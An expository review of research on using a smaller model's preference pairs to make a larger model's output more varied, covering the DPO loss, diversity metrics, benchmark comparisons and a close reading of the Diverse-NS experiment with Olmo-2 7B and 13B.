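# Using a smaller language model's preference data to give a larger model a trait such as output diversity

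## Preference training, output diversity and weak supervision

Developers often train a language model on text or judgments from another model. The other model is usually stronger, but it can also be smaller. The smaller model writes two responses to each prompt, or marks which of two responses is better, and the larger model trains on those preferences. The usual aim is higher accuracy. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) aimed instead for more varied writing. They trained a 13B model (one with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) on pairs of stories from a 7B model in the same family.

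A behavioural trait is a measurable tendency in how a model responds, as distinct from whether its answers are correct. Variety, length and agreement with the user are examples. The teacher is the model that supplies the data, and the student is the model that trains on it. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together and trains in similar ways. The 7B and 13B models in the story experiment both belong to the Olmo-2 family.

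### How a model produces text, and how fine-tuning changes it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the text so far, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

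How much a model's outputs differ depends partly on sampling settings. The best known is temperature, which concentrates sampling on the likeliest tokens when low and spreads it out when high. Raising the temperature usually does little to fix repetitive output. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that such settings mainly change a text's wording and have little effect on its meaning. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, more than a tenth were named Astrid. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem, because quality dropped sharply. This is why researchers want to change the probabilities the model itself assigns to tokens.

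Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by imitation. Developers collect prompts with suitable responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. SFT minimises the average of $-\log q(a \mid h)$ over the training data (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*), where $h$ is the context (the prompt plus the response so far), $a$ is the next token in the training response, and $q(a \mid h)$ is the model's probability for that token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 0.11 for a token with probability 0.9. SFT thus makes the student more like its training data, whatever their quality. If a weaker model wrote the data, the student can get worse, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.

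### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks carry no information about how good either response is on an absolute scale. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a model on such pairs with this loss, averaged over the dataset:

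$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response is $y_l$ (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before DPO. The difference $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is how much training has changed the log probability of the chosen response, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the student to the reference; Lanchantin and colleagues use 0.1.

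The formula comes from an older two-stage procedure, in which developers first fit a reward model to human judgments and then tune the language model to earn high reward without straying far from the reference. The best model for that objective satisfies $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the standard Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ applied to the difference between their rewards. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the DPO loss.

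For example, suppose that the reference model gives the chosen story a log probability of −120 and the rejected story −110, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

| State of the student | Log probability, chosen | Log probability, rejected | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −118 | −113 | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
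| Both down | −123 | −118 | −3 | −8 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both up equally | −117 | −107 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0.693 |

The loss depends only on how much the chosen story's likelihood has changed relative to the rejected story's. In the third row, the chosen story has become about twenty times less likely than at the start, yet the loss is as low as in the second row. In the last row, both stories have become twenty times more likely and the loss has not changed.

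The same holds for each update. A gradient step on the loss raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by the same weight. In the example, the weight (leaving aside the constant $\beta$) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 once the difference reaches 5, so pairs that the student already orders correctly have less effect. If both responses open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel. A pair can therefore be useful even when the student already writes better than either response. Geng and colleagues use the term "delta learning" for learning from such a difference.

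Preference training also tends to narrow a model's output. Lanchantin and colleagues trace this to the training objective. If only reward mattered, a model that always gave the same top-scoring response would be optimal, even if ten others scored just as high. Keeping the model close to the reference model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the better one ends up $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

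How much diversity a model loses at each stage of post-training depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each training stage of two versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Instruct version's diversity was 38% below the base model's after SFT and fell another 23 points after DPO. The Think version, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering, was already 62% below the base model after SFT and fell only 4 more points after DPO. Think's SFT responses came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix, and Karouzos and colleagues link Think's larger loss at SFT to its narrower set of sources. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that a single teacher will produce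 varied output.

### What counts as diversity

Output diversity is how varied a model's text is, and the term covers several quantities that can change independently. In an example from Tevet and Berant, someone asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes, and the answers include "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". These responses differ a good deal in wording but hardly at all in meaning. A common measure of variety within one response is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Each answer gets the maximum score of 1 because it repeats no words. If a model always answered "It was pretty dull", each response would still score 1, although there would be no variety across responses.

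Real models show the same split. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version's score for variety of words rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The first score compares the number of distinct word sequences with the number expected by chance. The second is the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also reports low agreement between word-based and meaning-based measures. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) separates local variety, the distinct words inside one poem, from global variety, the differences between poems. In the 13B student of Deshpande and colleagues, a measure of local variety and a measure of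 global variety moved in opposite directions.

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety across responses by the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. With exact matching, this is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers, and 1 divided by that sum is the effective number of answers. A fair die has six effective answers. A model that simulates a die roll but answers 3 half the time and each other face a tenth of the time has a collision probability of 0.30, or about 3.3 effective answers. For longer texts, they replace exact matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

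None of these measures accounts for whether the extra variety is useful. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, point out that random tokens are maximally diverse and useless. They count only outputs that pass a quality threshold. For example, if four of ten programs run, and those four do three different things, the score is 3 out of 10. By that count, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base or SFT models, although they often looked less diverse on measures that ignore quality. In the programming tasks, the preference-tuned models' working outputs were more alike, but there were many more of them. A claim that preference training lowers diversity should therefore specify the measure used.

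Variety across responses is also hard to train with preference pairs, because no single response has that property. Lanchantin and colleagues sample many responses from the model, then use a rare, high-quality one as the chosen response and a common, low-quality one as the rejected response. DPO moves probability from the common response towards the rare one, which flattens the distribution. If the pairs come from a smaller teacher, however, they reflect what is rare for the teacher. A plot that the 7B model rarely produces may be the 13B model's most common one, and a pair that promotes it would then make the student more repetitive.

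### Weak supervision and the performance gap recovered

A stronger student model trained on a weaker teacher's supervision sometimes outperforms the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their experiments at OpenAI used a small model in place of human supervisors to study whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. The hope is that the student already has the ability and that the teacher's labels, even with mistakes, only need to bring it out.

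They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three models: the teacher, the student after training on the teacher's labels, and a ceiling, meaning the same strong model after training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as a fraction:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

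In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5B model label which of two chat responses was better, then trained a 4B model on the labels. Two researchers tuned existing methods for a week and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the project's researchers picked this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success.

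Calculating PGR requires a ceiling based on correct labels, which a trait often lacks. Higher accuracy is always better, but the right amount of diversity depends on the task, as Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, so any different answer is an error. A request to name any Spanish-speaking country has many right answers, and a request for a riddle has no fixed list of right answers.

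Even where a target exists, PGR is misleading when the student overshoots it. In the die example, the ceiling is six faces. If the teacher's effective number is 3, a student with 5 effective faces gets a PGR of 0.67, while a student with 9, which must be naming faces the die does not have, gets 2. PGR also assumes that the ceiling is above the teacher, but a small teacher may already be more varied than anyone wants the student to be.

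Skobelev and colleagues instead measure how far a model's diversity is from a target, which they take from human survey answers and human-written programs. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the human data, so 1 is a match, a higher value means too little variety and a lower value means too much. On the programming tasks, four models started at values from 0.74 to 1.64, so training for more diversity would have moved some of them further from the target. Fiction has no agreed reference population, and most researchers only report whether a score went up.

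### What a small model can supply

A small model can contribute the text of the preference pairs, the labels on them, or its own probabilities, and each can transfer the small model's habits to the larger model in a different way.

When a small model supplies the text for preference pairs, every word the student trains on may come from that model. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B student on pairs in which a 3B model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5B model from the same family wrote the rejected one. They labelled the responses by model size alone. Deshpande and colleagues had one 7B model write both stories in each pair, using its first draft as the rejected response and a redraft, written under instructions to avoid repetition, as the chosen one. The training data then includes the small model's habitual phrases and mistakes. Given the form of the DPO loss, those that appear more often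 in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or vice versa, should probably affect the student most.

A small model passes less to the student by labeling responses than by writing them. The responses come from another source, perhaps the student itself, and the small model only marks which of two is better. A hard label records just that choice, while a soft label gives a probability, such as 0.8 that the first response is better. The student is never trained on the small model's wording, but it can still pick up a consistent bias in the small model's judgments, such as a preference for longer answers.

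In deriving DPO, Rafailov and colleagues show that a tuned model and its reference copy define a reward for any response $y$ to a prompt $x$, based on the probabilities they assign to it: $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Suppose a small model has gone through preference training for variety. If a response has a log probability of −94 before this training and −90 after it, its reward at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.4. The small model need not have written the response, so the same calculation can score the larger model's drafts.

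### Four tests for a transferred trait

The statement that a small model is a good teacher of a trait combines several claims, and an experiment can support one of them without settling the others.

1. The student moves towards the trait. This calls for a comparison of the student before and after training, on the same prompts and at the same temperature, with a named measure. For diversity, a gain within responses is no evidence of a gain across them.

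2. The student moves further than it would on its own data. Deshpande and colleagues also trained an 8B and a 7B model on pairs that each had written for itself, and both became more varied on most measures. A gain after training on a teacher's pairs may therefore be due to the recipe. To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers need a second copy of the student that trains on its own pairs, equal in number and selected by the same rules.

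3. The student passes the teacher. For accuracy this is what weak-to-strong generalization means. A student that ends up between its old self and the teacher may only have copied; one that goes beyond the teacher has extrapolated from the pairs, which for a trait with no natural maximum can be good or bad.

4. Nothing else changes for the worse. Quality and accuracy are the obvious things to check, and length is the one that researchers tend to forget. Many diversity measures favour short texts, so selecting pairs for variety can amount to selecting for brevity. When Deshpande and colleagues applied the selection method of Lanchantin and colleagues to their own stories, the chosen ones came out far shorter than the rejected ones.

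## Whether smaller models give more varied answers

The simplest reason to choose a small model as a teacher of variety is that its own answers are more varied than the student's. Among instruction-tuned models (those post-trained to follow instructions), the smaller members of a family often give more distinct answers, but their answers are also worse on average. Among base models, which have had no post-training, the larger models can give more varied answers.

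### Counting distinct answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a riddle or a roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. They drew ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted how many were distinct. Two responses are distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They applied this rule with a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of responses. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of held-out pairs, so small differences between models' counts mean little.

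| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The smallest model in each family gave the most distinct answers, but variety didn't fall steadily as size increased. Llama's 405B model was more varied than its 70B model, and GPT-4o (2.88) was slightly more varied than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (2.65). In Gemma 2, nearly all of the drop came between 2B and 9B. A teacher half the size of its student may therefore give answers that are only slightly more varied than the student's.

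The utility column combines variety with quality. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who reads one answer and asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$, up to ten answers:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th answer, scored from 1 to 10 using a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The first answer has 22% of the weight and the tenth has 3%. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times gets a utility of 2.2, while one that gives ten different answers, each rated 3, gets 3.

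On this score, Gemma 2 2B still came first among all 20 models. Llama 3.2 1B, the most varied model in the benchmark, had the lowest utility in its family, and the 8B model had the highest. This suggests that much of the 1B model's variety consisted of poor answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B produced incoherent strings outside English, which made their answers look unusually diverse on a similarity measure.

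### Variety against quality

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 open models as a first step towards a router, a program that picks the best model for each prompt. They asked each model to list every answer it could think of and repeated the request until they had 50 answers. Their main score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the total that 50 distinct, top-quality answers would get. Unlike the utility score, it ignores the order of the answers. The table gives results on prompts from real users for the smallest and largest model of each family (for Qwen3, the largest in the study).

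| Family | Sizes | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-2 | 1B, 32B | 42.6, 30.4 | 3.0, 4.3 | 23.8%, 23.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 27B | 31.5, 29.2 | 3.3, 4.3 | 18.7%, 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31.4, 29.7 | 3.0, 4.1 | 16.7%, 20.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 70B | 20.8, 16.4 | 2.4, 4.2 | 9.7%, 12.0% |

In every family, the larger model gave fewer distinct answers, but they were of higher quality. On a score that counts both number and quality, the larger model scored higher in three families and about the same in Olmo-2. Sizes in between don't always fit the pattern. For example, Gemma 3 12B gave more distinct answers than the 1B model. Olmo-2 7B and 13B, the teacher and student in the story experiment, gave 33.8 and 29.4 distinct answers.

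On a second set of prompts, which the NoveltyBench team wrote by hand, mid-sized models had the best coverage. Llama 8B and Qwen3 14B beat both much smaller and much larger models. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models best balance distinctness and quality.

Model family mattered at least as much as size. In the router study, Olmo-2 32B gave far more distinct answers than Llama 3.2 1B, although the Llama model had led on NoveltyBench. Models gave answers one at a time in NoveltyBench and as lists in the router study, which may explain part of the reversal. Liu and colleagues also found that the best model for a prompt often changed when the answers were requested differently. A researcher choosing a teacher for its variety would therefore need to measure that variety with the same prompts that will produce the training pairs.

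### Size or training recipe

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. Developers may train the models in a family on different data or for different lengths of time, and the Llama models in NoveltyBench come from three separate releases. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reports a statistically significant negative effect of size on the variety of information in models' answers, but those models also differed in other ways.

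In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this question by comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version. They used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B and Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. They calculated the entropy of each attribute, which is zero if every story has the same label and rises as the labels spread out.

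Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues attribute this reversal to larger models fitting their post-training data more closely, which narrows their output if the data are narrow. In further experiments, models that fitted the post-training data better produced less varied output, and adding more post-training examples reduced variety further.

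If this explanation is right, small tuned models are more varied mainly because post-training changed them less. The larger student once gave more varied answers than its teacher and may still be able to. In NoveltyBench, when shown their previous answers and told to give a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. The student's base model might then be a better source of varied text than a smaller tuned model, although Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are poor or off topic.

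Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, also suggest that post-training reduces variety. They sampled up to 64 answers per prompt and grouped them by meaning. For a typical open-ended prompt, almost all the answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B fell into one group. The instruction-tuned 7B model's answers were just as uniform, while the 3B base model's answers stayed varied. They measured uniformity as the share of answers in the largest group, which is too coarse to separate two models near the maximum, so they could have missed a small difference between 3B and 7B.

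Some narrowing happens before post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares models' continuations of a text with the training data. Pythia models, which have had no post-training, were less varied than their data at every size tested, up to 6.9B. Olmo 3 7B was 12% less varied than its data with ordinary sampling and 33% less when the most likely token was always used.

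### Where post-training loses variety

Preference training is often not the main cause of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for 78% of the total loss of variety in meaning in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and 88% in Olmo 3 7B Think.

Whether a training stage raises or lowers diversity can also depend on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct version's diversity score from 0.105 to 0.141. The next stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, lowered it to 0.078. SFT can raise diversity as well. The Instruct version began from the Think version's SFT model, and a second round of SFT on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the first round.

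The Think version's DPO stage used about 200,000 preference pairs built by delta learning, the method of Geng and colleagues. Those pairs train the model on a difference in quality, and they didn't make its fiction more varied. Its variety score on story prompts fell from 0.240 to 0.205. Preference pairs probably increase variety only if the chosen and rejected responses differ in a way that favours it.

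Six further models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On average they kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Some of the diversity that post-training removes comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the diversity loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. A small model's extra variety may also come partly from mistakes.

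Preference data from another model can make a student's answers less varied. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), the same three researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B to new subject areas. They used a larger teacher's response as the chosen one and the dataset's original response as the rejected one. Quality in the new area improved a great deal, but the students' summaries became much more alike. The students were also trained on the teacher's responses with SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost variety was due to the preference pairs.

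### Models that are too varied

Small models can be too narrow for one task and too varied for another. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models with 2B to 4B parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had only about one-third to two-thirds as many effective answers as the human respondents. On the programming tasks, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, including Qwen3.5 4B, which was too narrow on the surveys.

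Fine-tuning on human data moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. After about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the match worse. Qwen3.5 2B matched humans most closely at the start, but its effective number of answers on one survey fell by more than half before recovering.

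Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's diversity can be from the target:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

$C$ is the collision probability, $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's distribution. The KL divergence measures how much worse $q$ predicts samples from $p$ than $p$ does. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The inequality holds for any target, including the output of a small model, so a student that imitates a small teacher closely enough will end up about as varied as the teacher, even if the teacher is too varied or not varied enough. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't train the student to match a distribution.

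### Training on a more varied source

Benchmarks of existing models can't show whether training will pass one model's variety to another. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on variety by training models on the work of human teachers and curriculum writers, which was clearly more varied than the models' own. They asked models to write maths problems and comments on school essays. Model size was a poor guide to variety on these tasks. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself less than Llama 3.3 70B, but Qwen2.5 7B was the most repetitive of the six models tested, much more so than the newer Qwen3.6 27B.

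Tan and colleagues then trained the 7B and 8B models, either by SFT on the human texts or by DPO with a human text as the chosen response and a model's text as the rejected one. Averaged over both tasks, DPO reduced the overlap in wording between outputs by 11% and their similarity in meaning by 16%. SFT reduced them by 13% and 21%.

Training hardly changed the kinds of maths problem the models wrote. Before training, about 96% asked students to do a calculation or construct something, such as a graph, and 96% of the acceptable problems did so afterwards. Human authors more often asked students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations. DPO did reduce the Llama model's wording overlap, measured with names and numbers masked, from 0.825 to 0.615. This was close to the human figure of 0.602, but only 76% of the model's problems were solvable.

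DPO did worse on the essay comments. The Llama model's comments became more repetitive, with wording overlap rising from 0.504 to 0.673, even though every chosen response came from a human teacher. The training loss collapsed almost immediately, which Tan and colleagues attributed to the obvious difference in style between human and model comments. The model could reduce the loss by learning that difference, without learning the range of feedback that teachers give.

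## The direct test with a 7B teacher and a 13B student

Deshpande and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published experiment in which a smaller model's preference pairs train a larger model of the same family to produce more varied output. They had one model write both responses in each pair, which reduced a problem with Tan and colleagues' essay pairs, where style alone was enough to identify the chosen response. The 13B student improved on most measures of diversity, but many of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that the smaller teacher's data worked better than the student's own data would have.

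### Building the preference pairs

The task was to write a story of about five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Psychologists use the same task to study human creativity. Deshpande and colleagues first collected 20,000 stories from Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-2 7B and looked for repeated patterns. Phrases like "As a" and "In the" appeared in 15,782 of them, nearly a quarter of the time at the start.

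They therefore asked the model for a second draft. They began the request by complaining about the first story, then asked for a new plot, new characters, a different opening and exactly the same number of words. They also ruled out stock openings such as "Once upon" and "In the". In the pilot, the second drafts scored higher on average than the first on all seven diversity measures, but only by 1% to 5%.

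For the main dataset, each model wrote 200,000 pairs of drafts, ten for each of 20,000 sets of words. The first draft became the rejected response and the second became the chosen one, provided that the pair met four conditions:

1. The second draft's quality is at least the median for all first drafts.
2. Its quality is higher than that of the first draft in the same pair.
3. Its diversity is higher than that of the first draft.
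4. The two drafts differ in length by no more than five words.

The quality score came from ArmoRM, a reward model that combines ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. The diversity score was entropy, which is high when the model that wrote a story gives its words a low probability based on the original prompt. A second draft therefore counted as diverse if the 7B model was unlikely to write it without the extra instructions, even if the 13B model was likely to. Entropy also scores each story separately, so a thousand second drafts with the same plot could all count as diverse.

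Only slightly more than 3,000 pairs met all four conditions. Deshpande and colleagues ranked them by how much entropy rose between the drafts and kept the top 3,000. They call the method Diverse-NS, for "Diverse, not Short".

Diverse-NS-Lite, a version that needs less compute, replaces the two scores with simple word statistics. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) replaces entropy, and the MAAS index, a formula also based on vocabulary and length, replaces the quality score. These statistics correlate only weakly with the scores they replace, at 0.20 and 0.24. The surviving Lite pairs also went through the final ranking by entropy, so the two versions are less different than they first seem.

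Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo-2 7B then trained on their own pairs, and Olmo-2 13B trained on the 7B model's pairs. All three used DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns two matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to an original matrix $W$ as a small correction. Here $BA$ had rank 16, so it could adjust $W$ along at most 16 directions. The corrections applied to two matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which relates words to one another. The 13B run took less than four hours on a single GPU.

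### Length bias and DivPO

The fourth condition matters because most diversity scores favour short texts. If a 50-word story contains 40 distinct words, its type-token ratio is 0.80. If the next 50 words add only 25 new ones, the ratio falls to 0.65, although the writing is no duller. In the stories Deshpande and colleagues collected, entropy and the ArmoRM quality score also tended to be lower for longer texts.

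To show what happens without a length limit, they applied Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a method from Lanchantin and colleagues. DivPO pairs the most diverse of the high-quality responses to a prompt with the least diverse of the low-quality ones. A response's diversity can be measured by how low a probability the model gives it, how rare its words are among the responses, or how diverse another language model judges it to be.

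In their own tests of DivPO, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to generate random people and counted the share of distinct names, cities and occupations. The average share was 24% before training. DivPO raised it to about 45%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 20%. When the model generated new preference pairs throughout training, DivPO raised it to 54%. The training and test prompts were the same, so these figures don't show whether the variety would carry over to other tasks.

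When Deshpande and colleagues applied DivPO to their stories, using entropy as the diversity score, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. With Diverse-NS, the average gap was 1.4 words. Training with DivPO made the students' stories shorter too, and the 13B model's stories shrank from 86 words to 72.

DivPO doesn't always shorten responses. On general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues found average lengths between 1,835 and 2,138 with their four stricter quality settings, close to the 1,915 of ordinary DPO. With the loosest setting, which counted the upper half of the quality range as high and the lower half as low, the average rose to 3,878. The diversity score may explain the difference. They used the response's probability, which falls with every added token, so a response can look rare just because it is long. A researcher using DivPO would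 need to check whether the chosen score favors long or short responses.

### Changes in the 13B student

Deshpande and colleagues tested the models on four tasks at temperature 1:

- **Word lists.** The model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and does so 100 times. BERT-large, a separate language model, turns each word into an embedding, and the semantic distance is the average distance between the words in a list. A second score is the share of distinct words across all 100 lists.
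- **Personas.** The model invents 100 people, and the score is the share of distinct first names, cities and occupations.
- **Object uses.** The model suggests uses for 15 everyday objects, such as a brick, with ten responses for each. The score is the semantic distance between the object and its uses, so it measures how far-fetched the ideas are more than how much they differ from one another.
- **Stories.** The model writes ten stories for each of seven new sets of three words. The scores include the semantic distance between words within a story, the repetition of short word sequences, and ArmoRM quality.

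The table shows the untrained 7B teacher and the 13B student before and after each kind of training. Higher values mean more variety, except in the last two rows.

| Measure | 7B teacher | 13B before | 13B, DivPO | 13B, Lite | 13B, Diverse-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists: semantic distance | 0.7480 | 0.7233 | 0.7282 | 0.7320 | 0.7364 |
| Word lists: distinct words | 0.6139 | 0.3421 | 0.3340 | 0.3310 | 0.3256 |
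| Personas: first names | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Personas: cities | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Personas: occupations | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Object uses: semantic distance | 0.8836 | 0.8943 | 0.8960 | 0.8974 | 0.8970 |
| Stories: semantic distance | 0.8499 | 0.8557 | 0.8555 | 0.8616 | 0.8614 |
| Stories: word sequences | 3.127 | 3.082 | 3.077 | 3.095 | 3.107 |
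| Stories: grammatical patterns | 0.572 | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.508 | 0.496 |
| Stories: quality | 0.1435 | 0.1571 | 0.1589 | 0.1585 | 0.1590 |
| Stories: length in words | 74 | 86 | 72 | 101 | 101 |

After Diverse-NS, the words in each of the 13B model's lists were further apart in meaning, but the 100 lists together contained fewer distinct words. Both can happen if the model reuses a small set of words with very different meanings. The number of distinct words fell under all three kinds of training, so chance is a less likely explanation, although all three comparisons rely on the same sample from the untrained model. A user would get a slightly better answer when asking for one list, but would see more repetition when asking a hundred times.

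The persona scores, which also measure variety across responses, rose from 41 to 45 in 100 for first names, from 35 to 39 for cities and from 19 to 20 for occupations. An unchanged model could easily produce differences this large between two batches of 100, so these results don't show whether variety across responses increased.

Deshpande and colleagues report no score for how much stories written for the same prompt vary, which would matter to a reader asking for several. They print two sample stories from models trained with Diverse-NS. One, which had to include "belief", "faith" and "sing", is about villagers who sing a magical melody under the full moon. In the other, which had to include "year", "week" and "embark", the characters find a frozen river singing an ancient melody by moonlight. The first also opens with "In a quaint little village", the sort of opening that the rewriting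 prompt ruled out. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but scoring each story separately would miss repetition between stories.

The trained student also wrote longer stories, which nobody had intended. The chosen drafts were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so the pairs didn't directly favour length. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the filters let through too many pairs in which both stories were long. Alternatively, the second drafts may have been more elaborate, and the student, with no word limit in its prompt, may have imitated this by writing more.

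The extra length makes the story scores hard to interpret because semantic distance, unlike most diversity measures, tends to be higher for longer texts. The score for grammatical patterns fell from 0.521 to 0.496, perhaps only because a longer story has more chances to repeat a sentence structure.

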